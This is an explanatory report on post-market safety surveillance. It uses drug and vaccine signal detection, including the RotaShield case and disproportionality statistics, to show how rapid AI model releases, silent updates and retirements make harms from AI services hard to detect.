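# Rapid AI model turnover and the time safety surveillance needs

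## How surveillance finds harms, and what counts as a version of an AI system

Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of evidence of harm after a product has gone into use. Regulators of drugs, vaccines and medical devices depend on it because the studies done before approval miss a good deal. It requires working out how many users came to harm, out of how many, and how many of them would have come to harm anyway. These figures are reliable only if the product stays the same while the evidence is collected, as a drug usually does. But companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replace their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, every few months. They also adjust the models' behaviour between releases, often without changing the name, and later withdraw them. Evidence about one model may not apply to the next.

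### Finding a harm after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs* that pre-approval studies usually include several hundred to several thousand patients. If a drug harms one user in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people will miss the harm about three times out of four. A trial that does catch a case will probably catch just one, which is too few to show that the drug caused the harm.

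So the agency keeps collecting safety data after approval. Doctors, patients and relatives can report an adverse event to FDA or to the manufacturer, which must pass certain reports on to FDA. These unprompted, or "spontaneous", reports go into databases, one for drugs and another, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), for vaccines. In its best-practice guide, FDA (2024) asks its reviewers to screen incoming reports every week for a new drug's first three years. Reviewers read individual reports to check whether the event followed the drug, stopped when the patient stopped taking it, and returned when the patient started again. They also use software to search the whole database for events reported more often for one product than for others.

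Reviewers look for a signal, which FDA defines as information suggesting a new causal link between a product and an event that is "of sufficient likelihood to justify further action to verify". When they find one, they check hospital records and insurance claims, or require the manufacturer to run a study. The result may be a new warning on the label, a letter to doctors or, rarely, a reassessment of the approval.

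Reports supply only the numerator of a harm rate. The denominator is exposure, the amount of use, which analysts measure in patients, doses, prescriptions or person-years (one person followed for a year, or 52 people for a week each). FDA often divides reports by dispensed prescriptions to get a reporting ratio, which it does not treat as a true rate of harm, because the two figures come from different sources and many events never reach the database.

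### Fifteen reports about a vaccine

RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, the most common cause of severe gastroenteritis in young children, went on sale in the United States after regulators licensed it on 31 August 1998. The figures here come from *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published in July 1999.

Intussusception is a bowel obstruction in which one segment of the bowel folds into another. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed it, compared with 1 of 4,633 in the control group. The rates were roughly 5 and 2 per 10,000, and with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible reaction, and CDC's vaccine advisers recommended watching for it.

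By early July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports. Whether 15 is a lot depends on the expected events, the number of cases that would have occurred in these infants if the vaccine had no effect. New York hospital records from before the vaccine gave a background rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses. CDC looked at the week after each dose, which makes 1.5 million infant-weeks, or about 29,000 infant-years:

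29,000 × 51 / 100,000 ≈ 15 expected cases

CDC put the expected number of cases at 14 to 16. Among the infants vaccinated before 1 June, the date of the dose figures, 11 had fallen ill within that week. The ratio of observed to expected cases was about 0.7 (11 against 15), which, taken at face value, would mean the vaccine protected infants from bowel obstruction.

CDC did not take it at face value, because doctors and parents report only some of the events they see, and nobody knows in advance what share. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an early British estimate that 10% or less of drug reactions led to a formal report, and a later systematic review that found under-reporting as high as 94%. Even severe reactions often go unreported. In Canada, only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national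 monitoring programme. If a database may hold a tenth of the cases or half of them, 11 reports against 15 expected cases is not reassuring.

Researchers at Northern California Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation with its own patient records, did not have to rely on reports. They searched hospital diagnoses and X-ray procedures for every case of intussusception among their infants, vaccinated or not. This let them calculate the relative risk, which is the harm rate among the exposed divided by the rate expected without the product. Never-vaccinated infants had 45 cases per 100,000 infant-years. In the week after a dose the rate was 314, and after adjustment for age the relative risk was 5.7. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50, so the data were consistent with anything from mild protection to a fifty-fold increase in risk. The interval is so wide because the figure of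 314 rests on one infant, who fell ill three days after vaccination. Investigators in Minnesota found a similar rate, 292, based on three infants.

CDC acknowledged that none of this evidence was proof by itself, but three separate sources suggested the same link, more data were months away, and the next rotavirus season had not begun. In July 1999 CDC recommended postponing use of the vaccine, and it later made that advice permanent in *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. Larger follow-up studies supported the suspicion. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance*, a 2001 analysis that matched VAERS against two other studies to see which cases each had missed, put the relative risk at 22.7 for the third to seventh day after vaccination and estimated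 that VAERS had captured 47% of the cases.

Even 47% probably overstates how complete the database was in July. A full course was three doses, so 1.5 million doses means at least half a million infants. At one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, the vaccine had caused at least 50 to 100 obstructions, but the analysts had only 15 reports. They detected the harm about ten months after licensing, with a product that had not changed and trials that had already raised suspicion.

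### What answers a request to an AI service

RotaShield doses were all nearly identical, but an AI service has no such ready-made unit. People usually use "the model" to mean the weights, the numbers set by training, but users never interact with the weights alone. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the parts of a deployed system into layers. The model layer is the weights, including any compressed form of them. The system layer is the machinery around the weights, and the surface layer is the access channel, such as a chatbot app or an API (the interface through which other software calls the model).

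OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for ChatGPT record changes at most of these points within eight months. The table also includes one difference between hosts, documented by Abraham and Bucknall.

| Part | What it does | An example of change or difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Produce the answer, word by word | 28 May 2026: OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant and kept the name |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of the user's text | 22 January 2026: GPT-5.2 Instant got a more conversational default personality |
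| Safety filters | Check requests and answers for prohibited content | Microsoft's Azure applies default filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not |
| Router | Decides which model answers | October 2025: conversations showing acute distress began going to GPT-5 Instant instead of slower reasoning models |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code or edit documents | 28 May 2026: GPT-5.5 lost canvas, a writing and coding workspace |
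| Memory | Feeds stored details about the user into later answers | Differs from one user to the next by design |
| Serving settings | Set numerical precision, speed and time for reasoning | 10 January 2026: OpenAI cut the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking |

When OpenAI cut thinking time, it meant to shorten two settings but accidentally shortened a third, "Extended", which it restored on 4 February. For 25 days, people who had chosen the longer reasoning got less of it under the same model name and menu label.

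Some changes matter much less. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and stated in its *Changelog* that the weights were unchanged. Anthropic says in *Model IDs and versioning* that it fixes the weights for a given identifier, but that updates to the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic (the step that picks each next word) occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. These differences are presumably minor for most users, but someone would have to test whether they are also minor for a rare harm, and changes to the safety classifiers are an obvious place to start.

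A configuration is the combination of weights, system prompt, filters, routing, tools, memory and serving settings in use when an AI system produces an answer. Two people who use "the same model" on the same day may be using different configurations.

### One request, several names

An API request is the simplest case, because the caller has to name a model. The sample request in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a developer reference page, consists of an access key, the model name gpt-6.2-astra and the message "Say hello in one sentence."

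Suppose a developer sends that message to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. The developer can give the model name as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, which identifies a snapshot, or one fixed set of weights. The shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the most recent snapshot of that version. On the day of the request, both may reach the same weights. If Anthropic then releases a newer snapshot, the alias moves to it, typically within a week according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, and software that uses the alias starts using a different model with no change to its code. The product name, "Claude Sonnet 4.5", covers both cases, and is the name a person would use in a complaint.

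A model's name does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic has left dates out of its snapshot names since the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot. OpenAI's gpt-5.6 looks similar but is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol. OpenAI introduced chat-latest on 5 May 2026 for the model then current in ChatGPT, and moved it to a new snapshot on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. A complaint about chat-latest from that summer could concern any of four models.

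Professional users lose track of versions too. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer running gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 in a live product asked whether the shutdown set for 10 December 2026 applied only to that snapshot or also to the alias gpt-5-mini. Hospitals that buy software built on a language model are further removed from the model's developer, and Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that they may not know when a vendor has updated the weights.

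Chatbot users send no model identifier. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers in their sample that run both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot was serving the chatbot. A single conversation can also use several models. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued with GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. Subscribers who used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model they could not choose from the menu. OpenAI announced these switches, but other changes are silent updates, which no provider publicly ties to a named version and date.

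### What happens to the count

Surveillance counts cases separately for each product. Suppose the maker of RotaShield had changed the formula three times in its ten months on the market and kept the brand name. Each of the four versions would have accounted for fewer than 400,000 doses, with about four cases expected and about three reported in the week after a dose. The one Kaiser infant who fell ill in that first week would count against a single version, and the other three would have no such cases at Kaiser. Analyzing the versions separately would hide a risk they all shared, but pooling them would dilute a risk that only one carried.

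So when a product changes, either the count restarts at zero or somebody has to show that the old count still applies.

Medical regulators face this problem too, although drugs change less than the other products they oversee. The maker of a generic drug can rely on the safety record of the original, but only after showing that its product has, with limited exceptions, the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form, and that the body takes up the drug in the same way (bioequivalence). Exposure to the two products then adds up, and the FDA expects some rare events to become apparent only as use of both grows. Vaccines and other biological products vary from batch to batch because they come from living systems, so FDA reviewers analyse suspected quality problems by lot number when the report gives one. Medical devices change through new parts and new software.

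In medicine, patients who took a generic drug often report the brand name, which makes it very hard for reviewers to work out which product was involved. A complaint about "ChatGPT" is hard to trace for the same reason, and it could refer to many more versions.

The larger difference is how quickly AI models are replaced. Weekly screening for three years requires a product that lasts three years, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4 to developers on 5 March 2026, GPT-5.5 on 24 April and GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Withdrawing old versions also removes another kind of evidence. With a drug, a well-documented case in which the harm returns when the patient takes it again can be enough to establish the cause. Nobody can run the equivalent test, repeating the request, on a model that has been withdrawn.

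There are three ways to respond to rapid turnover. Analysts can count harms faster, so that a signal appears while people are still using the version that caused it. They can carry evidence over from one version to the next, either through a comparability exercise, which is a structured test of whether the old evidence still applies, or through statistical methods that use data from one version to improve estimates for related versions. Or providers can keep versions available for longer, which uses computing capacity and leaves known flaws in use.

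## How much use and time a signal needs

Whether analysts can detect a harm while people are still using the version that causes it depends on how often the harm occurs without the product, how much the product raises that rate, how many people use the version and for how long, and what share of cases is recorded. Short calculations relate these quantities, and for drugs the results can be compared with measured delays.

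### When no harm has appeared

Suppose n people have used a product and none of them came to harm. If the true risk per person is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high p could plausibly be, an analyst sets that chance at 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n users have no events, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases is therefore compatible with a risk of 1 in 1,000.

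Many trials are smaller than that. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. A median of 1,787 people had taken each medicine before approval, or 333 for medicines that treat rare diseases. If none of them had a particular harm, its true risk could still be about 1 in 600, or 1 in 110 for the rare-disease medicines. Harms that take time to develop can be more common and still go unseen. The international guideline on long-term medicines calls for only 100 patients with a year of use, so a harm that appears after a year could affect 3% of patients and still be absent from the trial.

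The same rule applies to conversations. A developer who runs 30,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous answers can put the upper limit on their rate at 1 in 10,000, provided the tests resemble real use, which is a large assumption. A service handling 10 million conversations a day could give 1,000 dangerous answers daily and still be within that limit.

After release, the rule is weaker because some harm goes unreported. If one harmed user in 100 files a report, the upper limit for a million users with no reports is 3 in 10,000, the same as for 10,000 closely observed users with no harm. That is a hundred times higher than the limit would be if every harmed user filed a report.

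### How many expected events a signal takes

Many of the harms that worry people about AI, such as suicide, also happen to people who never use it, so some cases among users are expected even if AI causes none. The analyst has to judge whether the count exceeds this expected number, E, by more than chance would explain. If cases are rare and independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean.

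A harmless product produces more than E + 1.645√E cases only about 5% of the time, so the analyst can raise the alarm above that line. If the product multiplies the risk by r, the count centres on rE instead, and 80% of the time it lands above rE − 0.842√(rE). Setting the two lines equal gives the smallest E at which the analyst has an 80% chance of catching the harm:

E + 1.645√E = rE − 0.842√(rE)

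E = [(1.645 + 0.842√r) / (r − 1)]²

For a product that doubles the risk (r = 2), the bracket is (1.645 + 1.191)/1 = 2.836, and its square is about 8, so the analyst needs about 8 expected events. The alarm line is then 12.7 events, and a doubled risk would produce about 16. The analyst needs 29 expected events for r = 1.5 and 165 for r = 1.2. Halving the excess risk roughly quadruples the number needed, so r = 1.1 takes about 640.

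The formula slightly underestimates the number of expected events needed when counts are small. In an exact Poisson calculation with 8 expected events, the alarm threshold is 14 cases and a doubling is detected 73% of the time. Reaching 80% takes nine or ten expected events. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, also starts from Poisson counts in its guidance on planning such studies, but warns that real data often vary more, which is another reason to treat these numbers as minimums. It adds that the size of excess risk worth detecting is to some extent an arbitrary choice.

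E must also be limited to expected events that somebody records. For RotaShield, CDC expected about 15 cases, which in theory was enough to detect a relative risk of 1.7, but under-reporting hid a much larger effect.

### Five versions instead of one

With 50 expected events for a single product, an analyst can detect a relative risk as small as about 1.37. If the maker replaces the product four times and use divides evenly among the five versions, each version has 10 expected events, and the smallest relative risk the analyst can detect for each rises to about 1.89.

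If all five versions share a harm with r = 1.4, it adds 20 cases to the 50. An analyst who counts the cases from all five together has about an 84% chance of detecting the harm, compared with 37% for one who tests a single version.

Testing all five separately might seem to make up for this, since a harm that escapes in one version may show in another. It does give five chances of detection, but also five chances of a false alarm, and with harmless versions the probability of at least one is 23% rather than 5%. If the analyst tightens each test to bring the overall figure back to 5%, the chance of catching the shared harm in at least one version is about 64%. The alarm would also probably sound for only one or two of the versions, leaving the impression that the others were safe. (Checking the same version again and again as data arrive inflates false alarms in a similar way.)

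Combining data from all versions would dilute the signal of a harm that only one of them causes. Partial pooling is a compromise in which the estimate for each version also uses some data from related versions.

### Six weeks and 100 million users

Suppose a version stays in use for six weeks, slightly less than the seven weeks between the releases of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It has 100 million users for the whole six weeks, and the harm occurs at a background rate of 1 per 10,000 person-years.

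100,000,000 × 6/52 ≈ 11.5 million person-years
11.5 million / 10,000 ≈ 1,150 expected events

With 1,150 expected events, an analyst could detect a relative risk as low as about 1.07, or about 85 extra cases. If users or their families report only 1% of the events, the expected number of reports falls to about 12, and the smallest detectable relative risk rises to about 1.8. At that relative risk, the version would have caused over 900 extra cases.

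The formula can also be turned round to give the users that a six-week version needs for the same harm:

| Relative risk | Expected events needed | Users, every event recorded | Users, 1% of events reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.7 million | 70 million |
| 1.5 | 29 | 2.5 million | 250 million |
| 1.2 | 165 | 14 million | 1.4 billion |
| 1.1 | 640 | 55 million | 5.5 billion |

The last column is optimistic because it treats the 1% reporting rate as known. If people reported 2% of cases, a harmless product would generate twice the expected number of reports, and an analyst unsure of the reporting rate could not distinguish this from a doubled risk, however many users there were.

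When many events are expected, even a small error in the baseline can cause false alarms. With 1,150 expected events, the alarm line is only 56 cases above expectation, so a baseline that is 5% too low will set off the alarm about half the time for a harmless product. Baselines are rarely accurate to within 5%. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, a large test on vaccine data, compared rates after vaccination with historical rates in the same databases. It used outcomes that vaccines do not cause and artificial signals with known relative risks of 1.5 to 4. In the large databases, the method missed at most 20% of the artificial signals but raised false alarms for 20% to 100% of the unrelated outcomes. Adjusting for age and sex helped, but some systematic error remained.

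It is hard to find a baseline for chatbot users, since distress may itself lead people to use a chatbot more. Drug safety researchers face the same problem with antidepressants. In *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) point out that severe depression leads both to a prescription and to suicidal thoughts, so the drug can appear to cause what the illness caused. They add that such unmeasured differences are especially plausible explanations for small effects. A relative risk of 1.07 among 100 million chatbot users would be statistically detectable but, on its own, would provide almost no evidence that the chatbot caused the harm.

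Pooling all users can also hide a serious harm to a few of them. Suppose the version multiplies the risk by five, but only for the 1% of users who talk to it for hours each night. Across all users the relative risk is 1.04, or 46 extra cases, which is under the alarm line. Among those million heavy users, the analyst would expect about 12 cases and find nearly 60. Exposure figures by type of use would therefore help the analyst more than data on another 100 million users.

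For a mass-market chatbot, missing outcome data usually limits detection of harms that appear soon after use, rather than the number of users. A suicide attempt or a missed diagnosis usually ends up in hospital records that the AI provider does not hold.

User numbers matter more for specialised products. If 50,000 professionals use a tool for six weeks, the expected count of the same harm is 0.6, and even with perfect records an analyst could detect only an increase of about sevenfold or more. For a more common harm, at 1 per 100 person-years, the expected count would be 58, and an analyst could detect a relative risk of 1.35.

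Calendar time limits the detection of harms that develop slowly. Counting exposure in person-years treats 100 million people using a model for six weeks as equal to a million people using it for eleven and a half years, which is reasonable only if each week of use carries the same risk. If a harm takes six months to develop, such as a slow loss of skill or a deepening dependence, no user will have it when the version is withdrawn after six weeks, no matter how many users there are.

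### Signals from reports alone

All of this assumes the analyst knows the exposure. Outsiders studying AI usually have reports but no usage figures for each version, and drug regulators have often been in much the same position. Regulators work around this with disproportionality analysis, which compares reports with other reports. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed one of the standard measures using data from the British database of suspected drug reactions.

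Here is an invented database of 100,000 reports:

| | Liver failure | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | a = 10 | b = 190 | 200 |
| All other products | c = 990 | d = 98,810 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of Product X's reports that concern liver failure by the share for all other products, which gives (10/200) / (990/99,800) ≈ 5.0. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, which gives (10/190) / (990/98,810) ≈ 5.3.

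Both ratios become erratic when the numbers are small. For example, a single report gives a ratio of 100 if the number expected from the database is 0.01. Bayesian measures therefore pull such results towards 1, which statisticians call shrinkage. *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents*, an analysis of FDA reports, uses a version called the information component, which adds 0.5 to the observed and expected counts and takes the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Product X has 10 liver failure reports against an expected 200 × 1,000 / 100,000 = 2, so its information component is log₂(10.5/2.5) ≈ 2.1, equivalent to a ratio of 4.2. The same adjustment reduces the ratio of 100 to about 3.

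Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the usual thresholds. The PRR must be at least 2, with a chi-square statistic (a test of whether chance could explain the gap) of at least 4 and at least three reports. The lower end of the 95% interval must be above 1 for the ROR and above 0 for the information component. Product X meets all of these thresholds.

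Suppose the maker had instead sold Product X under five successive names, each with 40 reports, 2 of them about liver failure. The PRR for each name is still 5.0, but two reports are below the minimum of three. The information component drops to about 1.5 and the lower end of its interval falls below zero, so none of the five names produces a signal.

Giving a new version its own name can also weaken a signal by moving the old versions into the comparison group. A smaller database devoted to AI products might hold 1,000 reports for each of five versions of one assistant and 1,000 reports about all other products. If 5% of the reports for each version concern self-harm, against 1% of those for other products, the assistant has a PRR of 5 when its versions are counted as one product. The newest version counted separately has a PRR of only 0.05/0.042, about 1.2, because four-fifths of the reports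 it is compared with are about its predecessors, which have the same flaw. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a related effect in drug databases, called masking, where heavy reporting of an event for some products hides it for others.

Cutroneo and colleagues also warn against reading these ratios as risks, since a report database doesn't record how many people took the drug. News coverage or an official warning can increase reports even when the harm hasn't become more common. The methods work best for events that are rare overall but often caused by drugs. They work poorly for events with a high background rate, such as heart attacks and cancers, for which health records are a better source. Many of the harms people attribute to chatbots, including depression and suicidal thoughts, also have high background rates.

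Even so, the method has been useful for drugs. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tested PRR screening retrospectively on 405 important reactions added to European drug labels between 2003 and 2007. According to EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), the screening would have found 54% of them earlier than the established methods did, by an average of 2.45 years, and would have missed 27% throughout the study period. Staff would have had to assess about seven statistical alerts for each reaction caught early.

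When many people are exposed quickly, it can be practical to compare observed events with expected events from the start. Safety teams normally make this comparison only after another source has raised a suspicion. *Challenges and Innovations in Pharmacovigilance and Signal Management During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes how they used it to search for signals because there were so many vaccine reports. They could do this because they had established background rates.

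### How long drug harms took to surface

In practice, signals can take years to appear. Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, recalculated the PRR, the ROR and the information component every three months after six drugs went on sale in the United States. A signal appeared within 2 to 10 months for three reactions already on the label at launch, but took 18 to 44 months for three that were not.

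Much of that time was reporting lag. The median time between the start of an unlisted reaction and its report to FDA was 173 to 328 days, depending on the drug, and 99 to 126 days for the reactions on the label. The researchers then worked out when the signals would have appeared if every late report had arrived 15 days after the reaction began:

| Drug and unlisted reaction | Actual time to signal | With reports after 15 days |
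|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin (antibiotic), severe liver injury | 18–23 months | 9–11 months |
| Varenicline (for quitting smoking), suicidal behaviour | 19–24 months | 7–12 months |
| Exenatide (diabetes drug), pancreatitis | 33–44 months | 0–5 months |

The sample is tiny, and Hashiguchi and colleagues chose reactions that had attracted public concern and excluded slow-developing ones such as cancer. But if people reported AI harms at the same pace, the typical report about a model version available for six weeks would arrive after that version was gone, even if users had been warned about the harm.

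Official action takes longer still. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 71 (32%) had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) or an FDA safety communication. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half of cases fell between 2.5 and 6.0 years. Psychiatric drugs had nearly four times the rate of events of other products.

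A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), found shorter delays, though it also counted milder actions. It covered 52 cancer drugs that FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit, between 2011 and 2020. The study counted new entries in the ordinary warnings section of the label as safety actions, and 69% of the drugs had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Only 6 gained a new boxed warning. FDA had required follow-up studies with safety analyses for 13 of the drugs, and 12 of those had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues take this as a hint that closer study finds more safety problems, although FDA may also have required the analyses where it already expected problems.

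These delays cannot be applied directly to AI services because they end with a regulator's decision, which may come long after the first evidence. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a review of the world literature, found a median gap of 3 years between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal for drugs launched after 1960, and earlier reports did not lead to correspondingly earlier action. An AI provider can change a system prompt the same day evidence appears. It can also move all its users to a new model within days, whereas doctors take up a new drug gradually, and it holds records of the conversations themselves, for which pharmacies have no equivalent.

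Other differences make AI harms slower to find. Doctors routinely ask patients which drugs they take, but presumably few ask which chatbot they use, let alone which version. The products Downing and colleagues studied also mostly stayed the same for the whole 4.2 years, while an AI company releasing a model every seven weeks would release about 30 in that time.

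## How long AI versions stay in use

GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4, but people may use a version for longer than that because old versions usually stay available for months after their successors come out. Some customers switch at once, and others stay until the old version is withdrawn.

The release interval is the time between a provider's new versions. A version's official life runs from its release to its retirement, when it stops answering. Its usage half-life is the time its share of use takes to fall by half. Surveillance depends mostly on the half-life, which largely determines how much exposure a version accumulates. Providers publish release and retirement dates but seldom publish usage data.

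### Time between releases

Anthropic released six versions of Claude Opus, one of its larger models, in ten months: on 24 November 2025 and on 5 February, 16 April, 28 May, 24 July and 22 September 2026. The gaps were 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, an average of 60.

Opus is only one of Anthropic's lines. The community-edited site endoflife.date, which tracks how long software makers support their products, lists 16 Claude models released between 24 November 2025 and 9 November 2026, on 13 different days that were on average 29 days apart. But Anthropic updates its lines at very different rates. The last three gaps between releases in the mid-sized Sonnet line were 141, 133 and 90 days, and Haiku, the small and cheap line, went 357 days without a new version. A company that ran its customer service on Haiku could have used the newest version for almost a year without switching models.

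OpenAI has released models at a similar pace to Opus. It released seven numbered versions in the 336 days from GPT-5 (7 August 2025) to GPT-5.6 (9 July 2026), an average of 56 days apart. These gaps were also uneven. GPT-5.1 came 98 days after GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 came 50 days after GPT-5.4.

Industry-wide release counts depend almost entirely on how a release is defined. Vercel, a company whose AI Gateway routes developers' requests to hundreds of models, writes in its *AI Gateway production index* that new models appear weekly. *The AI colander* (2026), a post on the investor Tomasz Tunguz's blog, counts only changes in the leading model and finds that the average leader keeps its place for 41 days. *Model release exhaustion*, on the same blog, counts only gains of at least three points on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

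| What counts as a release | Typical interval |
|---|---|
| Any new model from any company | about a week |
| Any new Claude model | 29 days |
| A new best model on the market | 41 days |
| A new Claude Opus | 60 days |
| A gain of three or more index points | about 3.5 months |
| A new Claude Haiku | 357 days |

The 3.5-month figure is a median over a sample that starts in November 2025, so it may rest on only a few steps. It is also the wrong measure for safety, because new weights can change how a model responds to a suicidal user without changing its scores on reasoning or coding tests. The relevant interval for surveillance is the time between versions that replace each other for the same users, which ranges from about two months to a year for the model lines above.

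### From release to retirement

Both companies announce a model's retirement before it takes effect and call the model deprecated in the meantime. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a deprecated model as one that still works but that the company no longer recommends. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic also closed deprecated models to new customers, but the current definition omits that condition.

The table gives the API dates for ten versions. For OpenAI's models, the release date is the one in the snapshot's name.

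| Version | Released | Retirement announced | Last day | Official life | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 4 Mar 2024 | 30 Jun 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 months | 189 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 Feb 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12 months | 114 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 13 months | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
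| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 14 months | 60 days |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 months | 92 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 months | 92 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months | 183 days |
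| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 | 17 months | 182 days |

Anthropic's larger models used to last close to two years and now last a little over one. Its small models have tended to last longer (Claude Haiku 3 ran for 25 months). None of the ten models lasts three years, the period during which FDA does weekly screening for a new drug.

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It acknowledges drawbacks, including that researchers lose access to models they are studying or want to compare. It has promised to preserve the weights of the models it releases publicly, so researchers could study these models later if Anthropic also gave them access to the weights.

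### Notice promised and notice given

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but every notice since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days.

Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each model, normally a year after release, and it has not retired any model before that date. Early in 2026 it listed 5 August 2026 as the earliest date for Opus 4.1, and it retired the model that day. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lasted a month beyond their dates, and Sonnet 4.5 lasted two months. Haiku 4.5 passed its date, 15 October, with no retirement announced. Anyone planning a study of a Claude model through the API can therefore count on a year of access, but probably not much more than 14 months.

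OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, and three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1 all received the promised six months, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions received three. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that they would shut down on 14 January 2027. The policy allows a faster timeline when "safety or compliance concerns" require one, but on its deprecation page OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice. These models do not look like specialised variants either, since OpenAI's examples of those are chat, coding and research versions of a general model.

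Researchers can rerun a set of test prompts on the old model within three months, but that is hardly enough time to get ethical approval, recruit users and follow them long enough to see a harm develop.

### One model, several last days

All these dates apply to the providers' own APIs. Anthropic's also cover the Claude services it runs itself on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but Amazon and Google set their own schedules for Amazon Bedrock and Google's own Claude service. DigitalOcean, a smaller host, offered Claude 3 Opus until 25 February 2026, according to its *Model Support Policy*, seven weeks after Anthropic had shut it down. It dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same day as Anthropic. DigitalOcean normally gives 14 days' notice, and for the final week the model is missing from the control panel but software can still use it. A harm report from February 2026 that names Claude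 3 Opus could therefore be correct, even though Anthropic lists the model as retired by then.

Consumer products follow a different schedule, as in the case of GPT-4o. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024, according to *ECI frontier trend*, a list of leading models maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users the same day. Many protested, some because they had come to treat the model as a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

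OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from free ChatGPT users in August 2025 and from subscribers in February 2026, and will withdraw it from developers in January 2027. It also changed the model several times while keeping the name. The gap was even wider for GPT-5.1, which lasted about four months in ChatGPT and will have lasted 17 in the API.

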